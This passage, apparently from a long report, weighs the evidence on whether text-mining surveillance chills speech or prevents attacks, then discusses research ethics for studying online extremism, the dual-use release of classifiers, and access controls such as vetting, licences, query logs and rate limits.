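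Even the 10% figure is uncertain, because online surveillance could have affected every reader, leaving no true control group. Interest in terrorism was probably high just before the disclosures, after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 and the murder of a soldier in London in May, so some fall in June was likely even without the disclosures.

The long-term decline is even more doubtful. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in the Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, notes that the article counts cover only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney compared these counts with total Wikipedia traffic on all platforms, which kept growing. A gradual switch to phones could produce the difference between the two trends even if no reader was afraid, though it explains a sudden drop less well.

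Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney treats this as a sign of avoidance because it was higher than the other ratings, but it is below the midpoint of 3, so the typical respondent leaned slightly towards not avoiding the topic.

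Other early studies found less evidence of self-censorship. Sören Preibusch examined searches on Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity. People changed their behaviour immediately after the disclosures, but according to Penney's summary, the change "faded quickly". In a 2013 experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little evidence that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform. But participants chose whether to accept that risk, and those who already meant to conform may have been more willing to accept it.

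Penney has since become more confident. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, part of a later book, he says there is clear and compelling evidence of an effect on tens of millions of people, maybe more. The Wikipedia data cannot support that number, because they count page views, not readers, and the estimated drop was under a million views a month.

### Experiments and records of what people post

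An experiment can rule out other causes by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance. Elizabeth Stoycheff did this with 255 people in *Under Surveillance* (2016). Participants saw an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State and rated how willing they would be to comment on, share or like it.

The reminder's effect depended on whether participants thought that most people disagreed with them and whether they considered government surveillance justified. People who accepted surveillance as necessary became less willing to express a minority view when they believed the government was watching. Because the effect varied, the study gives no single figure for how much speech surveillance suppresses. It also measured what participants said they would do about an invented post, not what they actually did. The study may understate the effect, because people who received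 no reminder had also lived through the Snowden news.

Studies of what people actually post can reach different conclusions from studies that ask people about their fears. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel analysed the text of more than 300 million tweets to study what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known critics. The imprisoned critics dissented less after their release, but their followers criticised the ruling family more. The study covered arrests rather than monitoring, and followers who quietly stopped posting would be hard to notice among thousands who became angry. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that more repression always reduces speech.

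### Interviews with people who expect surveillance

Murray and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, journalists and human-rights defenders. The researchers deliberately chose people who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The interviewees overwhelmingly described censoring themselves, avoiding others whom the state might be watching, and losing the trust they needed to organise.

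A Ugandan critic who used to speak bluntly on television now talks "in parables", partly because frightened station owners asked for restraint. An activist in Zimbabwe stopped organising big demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends instead. Another Zimbabwean, who felt protected by being well known, said that about a third of their tweets came from people who were afraid to post the material themselves. A text-mining tool would attribute those opinions to one account, and the people who held them would seem to have said nothing.

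Interviews can show how fear works, which page views cannot. But this study had no comparison group and did not count how often each effect occurred, and because of how it selected interviewees, it cannot be used to estimate how many Ugandans or Zimbabweans censor themselves. Interviewees also faced informers, prison and, in Zimbabwe, forced disappearance. Murray and colleagues argue that separating the effect of one digital technique from the rest is untenable. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand fear, but a parliament deciding whether to permit a particular tool needs to know that tool's separate effect.

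*‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023) also studies Zimbabwe. Its title comes from an interviewee whom Murray and colleagues also quote, so the two papers share at least some interviews and should not count as independent confirmation.

Other researchers have heard similar accounts from exiles. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* draws on interviews with more than 80 activists, journalists and others who believe that their country of origin targeted them. Some exiled human-rights defenders told The Citizen Lab (2026), a research group at the University of Toronto, that they constantly felt monitored. Their belief that data was being collected often had a chilling effect in itself, so an inaccurate or even imaginary monitoring programme could do them some of the same harm as a real, accurate one.

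The evidence from democracies concerns milder consequences. Murray and colleagues cite British research on anti-fracking protests, which found that police cameras deterred local people from supporting a protest camp and that landowners withdrew their help after police contacted them. A study of protest policing in The Hague, described in Big Data & Society (2025), also reports a chilling effect. According to the study, human-rights experts are less concerned about anonymous information on crowd size and routes than about facial recognition. This supports distinguishing content-level from person-level analysis, though it doesn't show how much fear each produces.

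### The 2026 United Nations study

The largest recent project is *Pushed into the Shadows*, a global study by Pete Fussey, Daragh Murray and Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association. Murray's research at Queen Mary University of London examines how AI systems that rely on extensive data collection change people's everyday behaviour, according to the university's *AI in surveillance*.

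Romero (2026), in *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide*, says the study includes information from 84 states and other entities with different political systems. It draws on testimony from 152 activists, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* (2026). An average of fewer than two activists per state or entity is enough to show that similar fears exist in very different countries, but too few to compare one country with another.

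Some of the reported changes are concrete enough to check. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* describes organisations that removed critical vocabulary from reports to donors and relabelled human-rights work as neutral "aid". *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026) reports that other groups deleted their websites and archives to protect staff. A researcher could compare old and new versions of such pages, or count the sites that disappeared after a new monitoring law. This would measure behaviour without relying on people's memories of fear, although websites can also close because of funding cuts.

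Romero's study treats spyware, location tracking, facial recognition and the scraping of online data as one connected system. This makes sense from the point of view of activists, who seldom know which of these the state is using, but it means the study cannot show how much of the harm comes from text mining.

### What surveys add

Surveys reach more people, but their results depend heavily on the questions asked. PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed 528 American writers in October 2013 for its report *Chilling Effects*. Of these, 28% said surveillance had led them to curtail or avoid social media, and 16% said it had led them to avoid writing or speaking about a particular topic. Reports of behaviour are more useful than expressions of worry, but PEN had no measurements from before the disclosures, and worried members may have been more likely to reply.

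The Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (2014), a survey of 1,801 American adults, found that 86% were willing to discuss the Snowden disclosures in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them on those platforms. Some may have feared the government, but others probably wanted to avoid arguments with relatives.

A newer survey by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil-society organisations, found that 56% of respondents were concerned about AI surveillance online. This figure measures concern, which people can have without changing how they post.

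### Evidence that monitoring prevents attacks

Prevented attacks are as hard to count as self-censored posts, so agencies tend to publish the number of posts they flagged or describe a plot they foiled. A foiled plot is better evidence of a security benefit than a count of flagged posts, but investigators might have learned of the plot from a relative or an informer even without monitoring.

PRISM is unusual because there is evidence of both its harm and its benefit. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, examined the programme in its 2014 report on Section 702, the law that authorised it. In about 30 cases the board reviewed, information collected under the law first alerted officials to unknown terrorists or plots. The cases are classified, so outsiders cannot check them, and the figure is not a count of attacks prevented. Still, the cases are serious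 evidence that intercepting the communications of chosen foreign targets can help.

The board reached the opposite conclusion about bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In an earlier 2014 report, it could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which that programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Neither programme searched public posts, but the contrast suggests that starting from a specific suspect is more useful than collecting data about everyone.

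Official evaluations of social-media screening are less encouraging. The DHS inspector general reviewed several trials in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017). In one, the immigration service concluded that its software was not viable for automated screening and that staff found applicants' accounts more effectively by searching manually. The inspector general found that the department had not set criteria for judging whether the trials succeeded. In 2021 White House regulatory officials rejected the department's plan to collect travellers' and immigrants' social-media names on more forms, because the department had not adequately shown that this would be useful in practice.

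These evaluations don't prove that screening cannot work. The trials are about ten years old, and current language models interpret posts far better than the software of that time. But better software would not supply the missing success criteria or show by itself that a flagged applicant was dangerous.

The Government Accountability Office (2023), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Capitol Attack* that all ten agencies it examined had identified potential threats before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) intelligence office did not consistently follow their own procedures for processing them. The DHS inspector general reported in 2022 that some of the office's analysts had also hesitated to report threats because of criticism of their earlier work during protests in Portland, which had included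 reports on journalists. In this case, past overreach may have made useful monitoring harder.

### Threats posted in advance

The best argument for monitoring is that many attackers reveal their plans. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (2021), Jillian Peterson and colleagues studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings between 1966 and 2019, and found that 79 (46.5%) had told others beforehand. Some did so online, but many did so in conversation or in letters, which software that searches public posts would miss.

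In September 2017 a YouTube user named "nikolas cruz" commented that he was going to be a professional school shooter. The channel's owner found the comment without special software and reported it to the FBI, which failed to identify the writer. Less than five months later Nikolas Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Anyone who opposes all person-level analysis has to explain why investigators should not have tried harder to find him.

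Searching for everyone who writes such things runs into the base-rate problem, even if every attacker posts a threat. Facebook alone took action against 19.3 million pieces of content for violence and incitement in the second quarter of 2022. Many were jokes, insults or software errors, and the figure is worldwide, so it cannot be divided by the number of American shooters to get a risk. But it gives an idea of how much more common violent language is than attacks, which are very rare.

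People who know the context can sort threats better than a word search can. *Student Threat Assessment as a Standard School Safety Practice* (Dewey Cornell and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,865 cases from 785 Virginia schools. When a school's assessment team had classified a threat as serious, the odds that the student would attempt to carry it out were about 12 times as high as for other threats. The teams also intervened and may have stopped some students, so the comparison is imperfect. The study isn't evidence for scanning the internet, because its cases began with a threat that had already come to a school's attention.

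Gaggle software automatically scans what students write in their school accounts. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officials in one Kansas district judged almost two-thirds of about 1,200 incidents flagged by the software to be non-issues, including many that came from homework. The others may have included students who needed help, but the count does not show that the software prevented any violence.

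### Warnings for civilians

Human-rights groups often want to warn people about an armed group rather than identify a suspect. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh (2022) used topic modelling on more than four million newspaper articles to forecast armed conflict. They focused on countries that had recently been peaceful, where past violence gives little guidance and changes in news coverage can add useful information.

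The paper's forecasts are for countries, so they do not require scoring individuals. Using a simplified model, the paper estimates that acting on the forecasts could save more than $1 trillion compared with waiting for war, even if the interventions were fairly ineffective. The forecasting test shows that text can help to predict conflict, but not that any government acted on a forecast or that lives were saved.

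Sentry, a system that the company Hala Systems ran in Syria, comes closer to a measured benefit. Observers reported military aircraft, software estimated where they would strike, and civilians received warnings through sirens and messaging apps. Hala estimated that the warnings reduced casualties by 20 to 30% in heavily bombed areas. This is weak support for mining social media, because the company was assessing its own product and the essential information came from people watching planes. But a useful evaluation would, like Hala's, measure deaths and injuries instead of alerts.

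### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

| Design | Example | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic before and after an event | Penney | A sudden change in what many people read | Whether fear caused it, and who stopped reading |
| Randomised experiment | Stoycheff | That a reminder changes stated willingness to post | Whether people post less in daily life |
| Interviews | Murray and colleagues | How surveillance changes the work of people at risk | How common the change is |
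| Survey | PEN America | How many respondents report holding back | Whether they would have posted otherwise |
| Official audit | DHS inspector general | Whether a programme met, or even had, a goal | How many attacks would have happened without it |
| Forecasting test | Mueller and Rauh | Whether text improves predictions | Whether anyone used them to prevent violence |

The evidence of harm is strongest for people who already have reason to fear the state. For the general public, it suggests a modest effect that may fade. None of these studies isolates the effect of text mining. The evidence of benefit is strongest for following up a specific threat or suspect. None of the evaluations shows that scanning the public's posts reduced the number of attacks, though this does not prove that it cannot.

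The decision then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Murray and colleagues argue that courts tend to favour surveillance because agencies can describe successful operations, while the harm to society remains uncertain. Romero wants governments to take precautions without waiting for proof of simple cause and effect. It is reasonable to expect the agency that runs a programme to produce evidence first, because it has the data on the results. An official could still fairly object that almost any programme would fail if an unmeasured fear were enough to stop it.

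Governments could run much better studies than the existing ones. *On the State's Radar* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that the UN recommendations include weighing harm against utility for each new technology in its particular setting. An agency could openly introduce a tool in a few randomly chosen regions a year before the others. Attacks are too rare for comparing their numbers to be informative, but evaluators could count the credible threats that the tool found and nobody else had reported. They could also compare the number of lawful posts about the agency in the two groups of regions, and ask people who had stopped posting why.

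## Research-ethics norms and what researchers say they do

Academics who study extremists online also have to justify their methods, at least in principle. At many universities, an ethics committee must approve a study involving people before it begins. The committees' rules grew out of medicine, where researchers had seriously harmed people in experiments. The most important rule is informed consent, which means people learn what a study involves and freely agree to take part. Conway (2021), in *Online Extremism and Terrorism Research Ethics*, explains why this rule is hard to follow when the people studied belong to a hostile group. A researcher who asked every commenter on the Northern Column's channel for permission would get few replies and might get threats.

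### Using posts without consent

The usual argument for not seeking consent is that a public post, like a letter in a newspaper, was meant for strangers to read, so a researcher may treat it like any other published text. But many people who post publicly don't expect a researcher to collect what they write. In *Catch 22*, Whittaker, Pearson and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which most Twitter users thought that researchers should ask before using tweets, although their answers depended on factors such as the size of the data set and how anonymous the users were.

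Researchers could try to respect those expectations instead of asking whether a page is technically public. Conway points out that members of the same forum may expect different things, so researchers still have to choose between the standards of the most open member and those of the most private. The forum's customs can help them decide. For example, users of illegal online drug markets often hold radical libertarian views, and some researchers have taken this as a reason to use their posts without asking. The only extremist material Conway regards as indisputably public is propaganda that a group produces for wide circulation. The Northern Column's appeal for riflemen meets that test, but a teenager's nervous question underneath it may not.

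Sold and Junk, in *Researching Extremist Content on Social Media Platforms*, note that a researcher can hardly get timely consent from the owners of 100,000 Twitter accounts. They suggest letting people opt out at any time, but this helps only those who find out about the project. Asking for consent can also do harm, because most people on extremist sites use pseudonyms and a message from a university intrudes on their privacy. Another compromise, which Conway mentions, is to ask a forum's administrator, but the administrator of a neo-Nazi forum has no obvious authority to consent for its members.

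Much research involves some concealment. Researchers join groups under neutral pseudonyms and only read. Ethics committees commonly approve this on condition that the researchers don't interact with anyone. Some groups make silent observation difficult. Conway describes a neo-Nazi forum that asked applicants to photograph a hand or wrist to prove that they were white. Scholars disagree about how much deception is acceptable, even with dangerous groups. Researchers' fake accounts also affect the data by inflating the follower counts of small channels, which may make those channels look more popular to others monitoring them.

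### Protecting the people studied

Sold and Junk want researchers to pseudonymise or anonymise data whether or not people consented. Pseudonymisation replaces each username with a code such as "user 417", which keeps one person's posts together. Anonymisation is stricter and requires that nobody can work out who the person is. This is often impossible with text, because someone who mentions a job, a village and a sister's wedding in three different posts may have revealed enough to be identified.

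Researchers also have to decide whether to name people in their publications. According to Conway, the extremism researcher J.M. Berger argues that names let others repeat a study and help the public understand a movement. Conway considers naming people almost never necessary, since a person labelled an extremist may lose a job or a social media account. Some people enjoy the attention, and white nationalists whom Berger had identified as influential used their rankings to promote themselves. In a later study of the alt-right, an American far-right movement, Berger named only Richard Spencer, who was already its best-known figure. Researchers also risk naming children. A 13-year-old Estonian boy allegedly founded Feuerkrieg Division, an extreme-right group that the UK banned in 2020.

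An exact quotation can lead to its writer even without a username, because anyone can paste it into a search engine. Lahnala and colleagues therefore printed only paraphrases in a timeline that follows one user from mild frustration about dating to violent talk about women. Paraphrasing protects people less than it used to, because someone with a copy of the forum could probably find the original using a search that matches meaning rather than exact wording.

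Publishing only totals and averages is safer. De Kock and Hovy (2026), in *Triggered*, studied how 36 violent or otherwise disruptive events affected Stormfront, Incels and r/News, a mainstream news forum on Reddit. They found significant responses to nine events on Stormfront and one on Incels. These results reveal nothing about any individual. Totals can still expose people when a group is very small. If a report states that all four teachers in a village chat shared a recruitment appeal, other villagers can identify them.

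Analysing only totals doesn't protect a group's freedom to protest, either. De Kock and Hovy also found that anger and the number of people posting on r/News tended to rise after increases in news coverage of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. The finding is useful to social scientists, but an interior ministry could use the same calculation to anticipate unrest after a police killing, without identifying anyone until people gathered in the street.

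Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what the research question requires. Sold and Junk add questions about storage, such as where the data are kept, whether the researcher can trust the software company, and whether the files need encryption. They also include a principle of justice, under which minorities should not bear the burdens of research while the majority enjoys the benefits. A committee could use this principle to ask for a classifier's error rates on dialect and on ordinary Muslim religious writing, which are missing from the published tests.

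Guidance increasingly covers researchers' safety as well. Of the 39 extremism researchers Whittaker and colleagues interviewed, nine had received death threats. Others described intrusive thoughts or hallucinations after watching violent propaganda. About a third reported no harm beyond what they would expect in a normal job. Some measures that protect researchers, such as pseudonyms and silent observation, also mean that the people they study know less about who is watching them.

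### Hacked data

Conway leaves leaked and hacked data for others to discuss. In *Ethical Conundrums*, Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) describe how they obtained approval from an Australian university to use two hacked collections. One comes from Iron March, a neo-fascist forum that went offline in 2017 and whose database appeared online two years later. The other contains more than 40 million posts, some of them private, from Gab, a lightly moderated social network. The researchers look for differences between people who only talk about extremist ideas and people who go on to violence.

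The team followed six criteria that the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had proposed for hacked data. Under these criteria, researchers should weigh risks against benefits, show that the data are unique, deal with consent, record where the data came from, protect privacy and obtain a committee's approval. Waldek and colleagues argued that the collections were irreplaceable, because Gab blocks automated collection and Iron March's users wrote with little fear of being watched. To ask for consent, the team would have had to identify pseudonymous users. Some may since have left the movement, and a letter about their old posts could shame them or even draw them back. The committee waived consent, and in return the researchers promised to replace usernames with codes and avoid direct quotation.

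Nathaniel Poor and Roei Davidson reached the opposite decision about hacked data from Patreon, a site where people pay artists and writers. They concluded that "we want this data but we don't need it", because they could get similar information elsewhere. Both teams based their decisions on whether they needed the data, so they disagreed less than those decisions suggest.

The test's weakness is that the more carefully people have hidden something, the less likely it is to be available from another source. Gab's private messages are valuable to researchers partly because their writers did not intend to publish them, and a security agency could use the same reasoning to justify reading almost any private conversation. The Australian team has a stronger case because it also promised safeguards and submitted to outside review. But its safeguards can only limit further harm, since anyone who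 obtains the original files can match a sentence to a username.

Researchers also differ on whether to share data. Sold and Junk recommend public repositories for data and code, so that others can repeat a study. Waldek and colleagues will not share the Gab files, because the group that supplied them, Distributed Denial of Secrets, gives them only to verified journalists and researchers. In 2016 two Danish students published profiles they had collected from the dating site OkCupid, including usernames and sexual preferences, and argued that the information was already public. But it had been visible to other people looking for a partner, and publishing it as a file let any employer or relative search it.

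### Telling the police

Most researchers would report a credible plan to kill someone, and some are legally required to. Conway notes that in many EU countries it is a crime not to report certain planned offences, including terrorist attacks. Waldek and colleagues told their committee that they would pass on specific threats to public safety, although replacing usernames would limit what they could tell the police about a person.

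Guidance conflicts more over people who are not planning an attack. Conway writes that in most jurisdictions the duty to avoid harming research subjects does not cover information about their past or present crimes, but Sold and Junk give prosecution as an example of the harm that anonymisation should prevent. They say that researchers studying foreign fighters may have to redesign or abandon a project if they cannot stop others from re-identifying participants. Protecting participants from prosecution makes it easier to find people who will talk honestly about a war, but harder for victims to get justice.

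Handing over one threatening post is also very different from giving police an archive or the software that searches it. Brown and Cowls wrote in 2015 that VOX-Pol meant to make its search and analysis tools free for academic research, but that access might later extend to activists and police. Officers could then run their own searches without researchers seeing whom they looked for. A researcher's promise to report only serious threats would not limit those searches.

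### What German monitoring groups do

Published guidance is mostly for academics, but small civil-society organisations do much of the everyday monitoring. For *Ctrl-F-Resist*, Steffen and Mihaljevic (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners from 12 German organisations between October 2024 and January 2025. Most of the organisations monitor the far right. The researchers transcribed the interviews on their own computers, deleted the recordings, and left out details such as an organisation's region or founding date, which could identify it in such a small field.

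The practitioners do most of their work by hand. They read channels in the Telegram app, repeat the same searches and take screenshots. One said saving a long comment thread can take a hundred images. Only two mentioned using their own collection programs. For these groups, the advanced tools in earlier examples are still mostly an aspiration. An official who wanted to misuse their work would be more interested in their archives than in their software.

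The most common request was for better search. Participants wanted to search all of Telegram, not just the channels they already knew, to get alerts around the clock, and to search what people say in videos and podcasts. Many were sceptical about automatic classification. One feared that errors would give a "watered-down picture" of the far right, and another said that a court might ask the organisation to explain how the program worked. This scepticism is more convincing because participants knew that their interviewers developed detection software, which gave them some reason to be polite about it.

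Not all participants agreed. One wanted a classifier to separate clearly threatening posts from unclear ones, and others wanted to track key figures and the spread of their posts. A preference for search also doesn't rule out analysing individuals. Some groups want automatic searches for the names of people the far right may attack. That is a good reason to search for a name, but an employer could use the same function to follow a union organiser.

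Data-protection law makes monitoring harder. One participant said that monitoring organisations work "like journalists, but are not journalists". They need to keep evidence in case someone sues them over a published claim, but the law limits what they may store about people. Some have reduced their monitoring or stopped. Opponents can also use the law against them, and one participant reported calls to "flood" such projects with requests for personal data. Organisations that want to share material often have to remove identifying details by hand first.

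These rules conflict with the norm of removing names, because groups that report crimes need names. One participant said that a screenshot of incitement to violence is useful as evidence only if it shows the account. An archive of such screenshots is a collection of files on individuals, even if the motive is good. Those people have privacy rights, and some may have done nothing illegal.

Participants were also concerned that a change in the political climate could lead authorities to treat their archives as illegal data collection or as "enemy lists", a phrase Steffen and Mihaljevic attribute to one participant. It is reasonable for an organisation to plan for this. A hostile government that seized an archive could prosecute the people who compiled it, or use the notes on sources and colleagues to find other critics. Deleting old material reduces both dangers, but it also destroys evidence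 that the organisation may need in court.

The sample is small and comes from one democracy, and the researchers recruited participants through a partner organisation and personal contacts. Steffen and Mihaljevic expect anonymity to matter much more under authoritarian governments. They suggest that threatened groups could collect evidence while partners abroad publish it. This would also allow the archive to be kept abroad, where local police could not seize it.

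### Ethics committees and the "Catch 22"

Many academics who study extremism online have never had an ethics committee review their work. Of the 39 researchers in Whittaker and colleagues' study, only 14 said they had gone through ethics review. Eleven had done empirical research without having to apply, seven of them in the United States. One student based there recalled that the committee decided the project was "not human-subject research" and did not review it further. Another seven said that some of their online activity was "hobby research" that their universities did not know about, such as collecting material to keep up with trends.

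These figures are rough because ethics review was not among the ten core questions. The researchers chose it as a topic only after noticing how many interviewees had raised it, and some interviewees may have gone through a review without mentioning it. Still, at least 11 studies or series of studies went ahead without one, so review is far from universal even at Western universities.

Interviewees who had dealt with ethics committees often had a low opinion of them. One complained that biologists and chemists were judging social-science projects, and another said that an application could take two or three years. Whittaker and colleagues sympathise but don't accept every complaint. One interviewee said that methods were none of the committee's business, but they disagreed because covert research clearly needs scrutiny. Committees may also have good reasons for a refusal that the researcher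 remembers only as unjust.

The "Catch 22" of the title is that many researchers wanted their universities to do more to protect them from threats and distress, but feared that a committee that learned about these dangers would stop the research instead of paying for support. One senior academic therefore discussed welfare with doctoral students privately and did not raise it with the university. Others admitted giving committees reassuring answers that did not match what they would do.

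The same incentive could affect what applicants disclose about dual use. Suppose a committee added a question about whether a government could use a new classifier against protesters. An honest applicant would have to answer yes for almost any classifier and might then wait a year for approval, while a less honest one would write that the software is for research purposes only and start work. Unless the committee can suggest practical safeguards, applicants may mainly learn which answer avoids a delay.

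Whittaker and colleagues recommend more conversation between committees and researchers, guidelines specific to this field, and published accounts of difficult decisions. The Australian project provides some support for the first recommendation. The ethics committee's chair advised the team before it applied, and Waldek and colleagues credit this with helping them get approval. Some interviewees also had good experiences with their committees. One team already had rules about breaks and mentoring, and its committee prompted it to write them down.

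### What authors answer on a checklist

Computer scientists may first face ethics questions when they submit a paper. The checklist at the end of Lahnala and colleagues' paper on the "Extremist Eleven" has questions on whether they discussed potential misuse and whether they described steps to limit harm, such as anonymisation, responsible release and access control. They answered yes to both and referred readers to the section on limitations.

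That section acknowledges concerns about privacy, false positives and stigma, but it does not restrict who may use the method. A separate ethics statement describes anonymisation and adds that insights into extremist groups could serve harmful purposes. To prevent this, the researchers say, they concentrated on models for early detection and intervention. This explains their intentions but does not limit how others use the models, since a ministry that wanted to find future dissidents would also describe its work as early detection.

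The researchers published their code and offer the data on request, which leaves them some control over it. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, partly funded the work through a grant to one of them. Security agencies were clearly among the foreseeable readers, though the grant is no evidence that the department uses the method. When asked about consent, the researchers said that they used publicly available data. They marked the questions about research with human subjects as not applicable, although they had scored the posting histories of 82 people who later joined incel forums.

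A single checklist can't show how most authors behave, but it does show that an author can answer "yes" without anyone checking whether the cited section describes a safeguard. These authors probably answered sincerely, since they had thought about harm to the people in their data, but they did not address what someone else might do with the program.

### The people whom ethics review does not cover

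A research-ethics committee examines a plan for a study, including whose posts the researchers will collect and how long they will keep them. Most of the norms protect the people whose posts are collected. If officials later use the software on people who were not in the study, such as bus drivers, the study's consent waivers, pseudonyms and deletion dates do not protect them. No one normally consults the committee again when a university licenses the software or its developer starts a company.

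The Australian project shows how this can happen even after an unusually thorough review. Waldek and colleagues plan to compare patterns in the hacked posts with indicators in three tools that practitioners use to judge whether a particular person may become violent. The project will avoid identifying individuals, but if it succeeds, practitioners could use its findings to assess people who never posted on Gab or Iron March. The researchers say there has been little research on how well those tools work. A false alarm could therefore harm someone outside the data set, and removing usernames from the original posts would not protect that person.

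| Norm | Does it hide people from readers of the publication? | Does it help if officials seize the archive? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising and deleting data | Partly | Yes, because officials cannot read what the project no longer has |
| Replacing usernames with codes | Yes, unless the text identifies the writer | Partly, if the project has also destroyed the list that links codes to names |
| Paraphrasing | Usually | No, if the archive contains the original posts |
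| Reporting only totals | Yes, except in very small groups | No |
| Encrypting files | No | Partly, but a court may order the researcher to unlock them |

None of these measures stops someone from downloading the software and collecting new posts, so a project can follow all of them and still publish a tool that works very well for finding protesters. The norms are still worth following because they reduce the risk that researchers will be forced to hand over data, and they protect many people from exposure.

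Steffen and Mihaljevic worked with a partner organisation to develop an open-source program for Telegram that searches text and images by meaning, transcribes audio and scores messages for conspiracy theories. Users without much technical knowledge can operate it through a web page. The researchers' ten design recommendations include deleting personal data and keeping reliable evidence, and none concerns misuse by others who install the program. The omission is understandable because the researchers were trying to help underfunded groups, but a small police force could also benefit from the program's ease of use.

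Published data can also be reused. The Stormfront and Incels posts that de Kock and Hovy analysed came from the *IYKYK* project, which had released 19.6 million posts from the two forums under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them, even commercially, if they credit the source. Using this release saved the researchers from collecting the posts again and made a seven-year comparison much easier. A security contractor could use the same files to train a program that profiles individuals.

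### Misuse statements, staged release and withholding

The easiest proposal to adopt is a better misuse statement. Kaffee and colleagues, who surveyed language researchers about dual use, have proposed a dual-use checklist that conferences could add to their existing forms. A useful statement about a recruitment classifier would name a plausible misuser, such as a ministry with its own labelled posts, and explain what work the release would save that ministry. It would also list what the researchers withheld and why. Reviewers could then check the statement against the files. Writing the statement might persuade researchers to remove account names before they publish, though it could not stop a ministry from misusing the release.

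Staged release means publishing a project in steps and checking for problems before each one. The Northern Column's researchers could first publish their results and error rates, then let a few outside teams test the classifier, and only later decide whether to release it to everyone. The order matters because publication is hard to reverse; other copies of the Iron March database remained widely available after the Internet Archive removed its own. But waiting helps only if someone looks for misuse in the meantime, and an agency that tests a classifier in secret would not report the results.

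Authors can also permanently withhold parts of their work, such as the trained classifier or the labelled posts. The classifier would save another user the labelling and computing, and the posts would let that user train a different program. Withholding either is less effective than it was a few years ago, because an agency can now use a large language model instead. Labelled posts are still valuable for measuring how often the model is wrong, but an agency that doesn't care about accuracy could do without them.

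The main scientific objection to restricting access is that it prevents other researchers from properly checking the tool. They need the labels to find out whether a classifier confuses religious language with extremism, and they may need the original posts to see whether the labels are right. As a partial solution, the project can keep the posts on its own computers, run other teams' programs on them and return only the scores. This protects the archive, but it costs money to maintain and lets the original team control who can criticise its work.

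Secrecy also hurts poorer organisations. The larger German groups have built monitoring systems that smaller ones cannot use, and one participant said that groups which train their own classifier often keep it to themselves because of the effort involved. Steffen and Mihaljevic call this a "manual labor trap": staff spend so much time on searches and screenshots that they have none left to build better tools. They also argue that reading hateful material for long hours is likely to harm staff. If every university withheld its software for fear of misuse, well-funded agencies would buy a commercial product, while the smaller groups would still do this work by hand.

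Both considerations favour deciding item by item what to release. Researchers can usually publish search and transcription software, which small groups badly need. The case for withholding is much stronger for lists of scored accounts, usernames attached to labelled posts, and classifiers trained to judge whole accounts. These save a security agency the most work, and a group that counts recruitment appeals can do without them. Withholding them offers only limited protection, since anyone with some skill can still adapt a published program to rank accounts.

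Ethics committees are poorly placed to make these decisions because they meet before the software exists and do not oversee independent organisations such as Human Rights First. Funders have more influence later on because they can attach conditions to a grant, such as requiring the recipient to consult them before selling the software or giving police access to it. They can also reduce the pressure to sell. Steffen and Mihaljevic want governments to replace short project grants with lasting support for shared open-source tools. Such funding would have given Human Rights First an alternative to venture capital when it wanted to expand Extremist Explorer, although a group that monitors extremists inside the government would be unwise to depend on government money.

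## Access controls set by toolmakers, platforms and AI companies

The operators of a tool, platform or AI model can refuse a user at any time and cut off one who causes problems, which an ethics committee cannot do. This should make them better able to prevent misuse, but they have to notice it first, and they lose money when they turn customers away.

### Controls that toolmakers can build in

Under vetted access, the maker checks who applicants are and what they want a tool for before letting them use it. Human Rights First took applications for Extremist Explorer, and Distributed Denial of Secrets still checks who receives its hacked files. Vetting is manageable with few applicants, but it checks people only when they apply. A doctoral student who passes may join a security contractor a year later and still have the password. Vetting also favours people with a university e-mail address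 over, for example, volunteers in a country where it is dangerous to register a human-rights group.

Developers who publish code can use a licence to restrict what people do with it. The Hippocratic License, for example, has an optional clause against mass surveillance. To enforce it, a developer has to find out about a violation and then sue, perhaps in the courts of the government that committed it. A company that runs the tool on its own computers can respond more easily, by closing the violator's account.

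Query logs record who searched for what, and when. Flock Safety, an American company that runs licence-plate cameras rather than text-mining tools, has police officers enter a reason for each search. In 2025 reporters at 404 Media obtained some of these records and found that local officers had run searches for immigration enforcement, although ICE had no contract with Flock at the time. The log didn't prevent the searches, but outsiders could discover them because public-records laws cover American police forces. Those laws wouldn't open the log of a company whose security staff had searched for its own bus drivers. An officer who expects an audit can also enter a vague reason, such as "investigation".

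Rate limits cap the number of searches. A limit of 200 a day would not affect a researcher who follows 30 phrases, but an employer who wanted to look up 10,000 workers by name would need 50 days. The limit would also hinder a researcher who needs a million posts, and an agency can get around it by opening several accounts or paying for a higher allowance.

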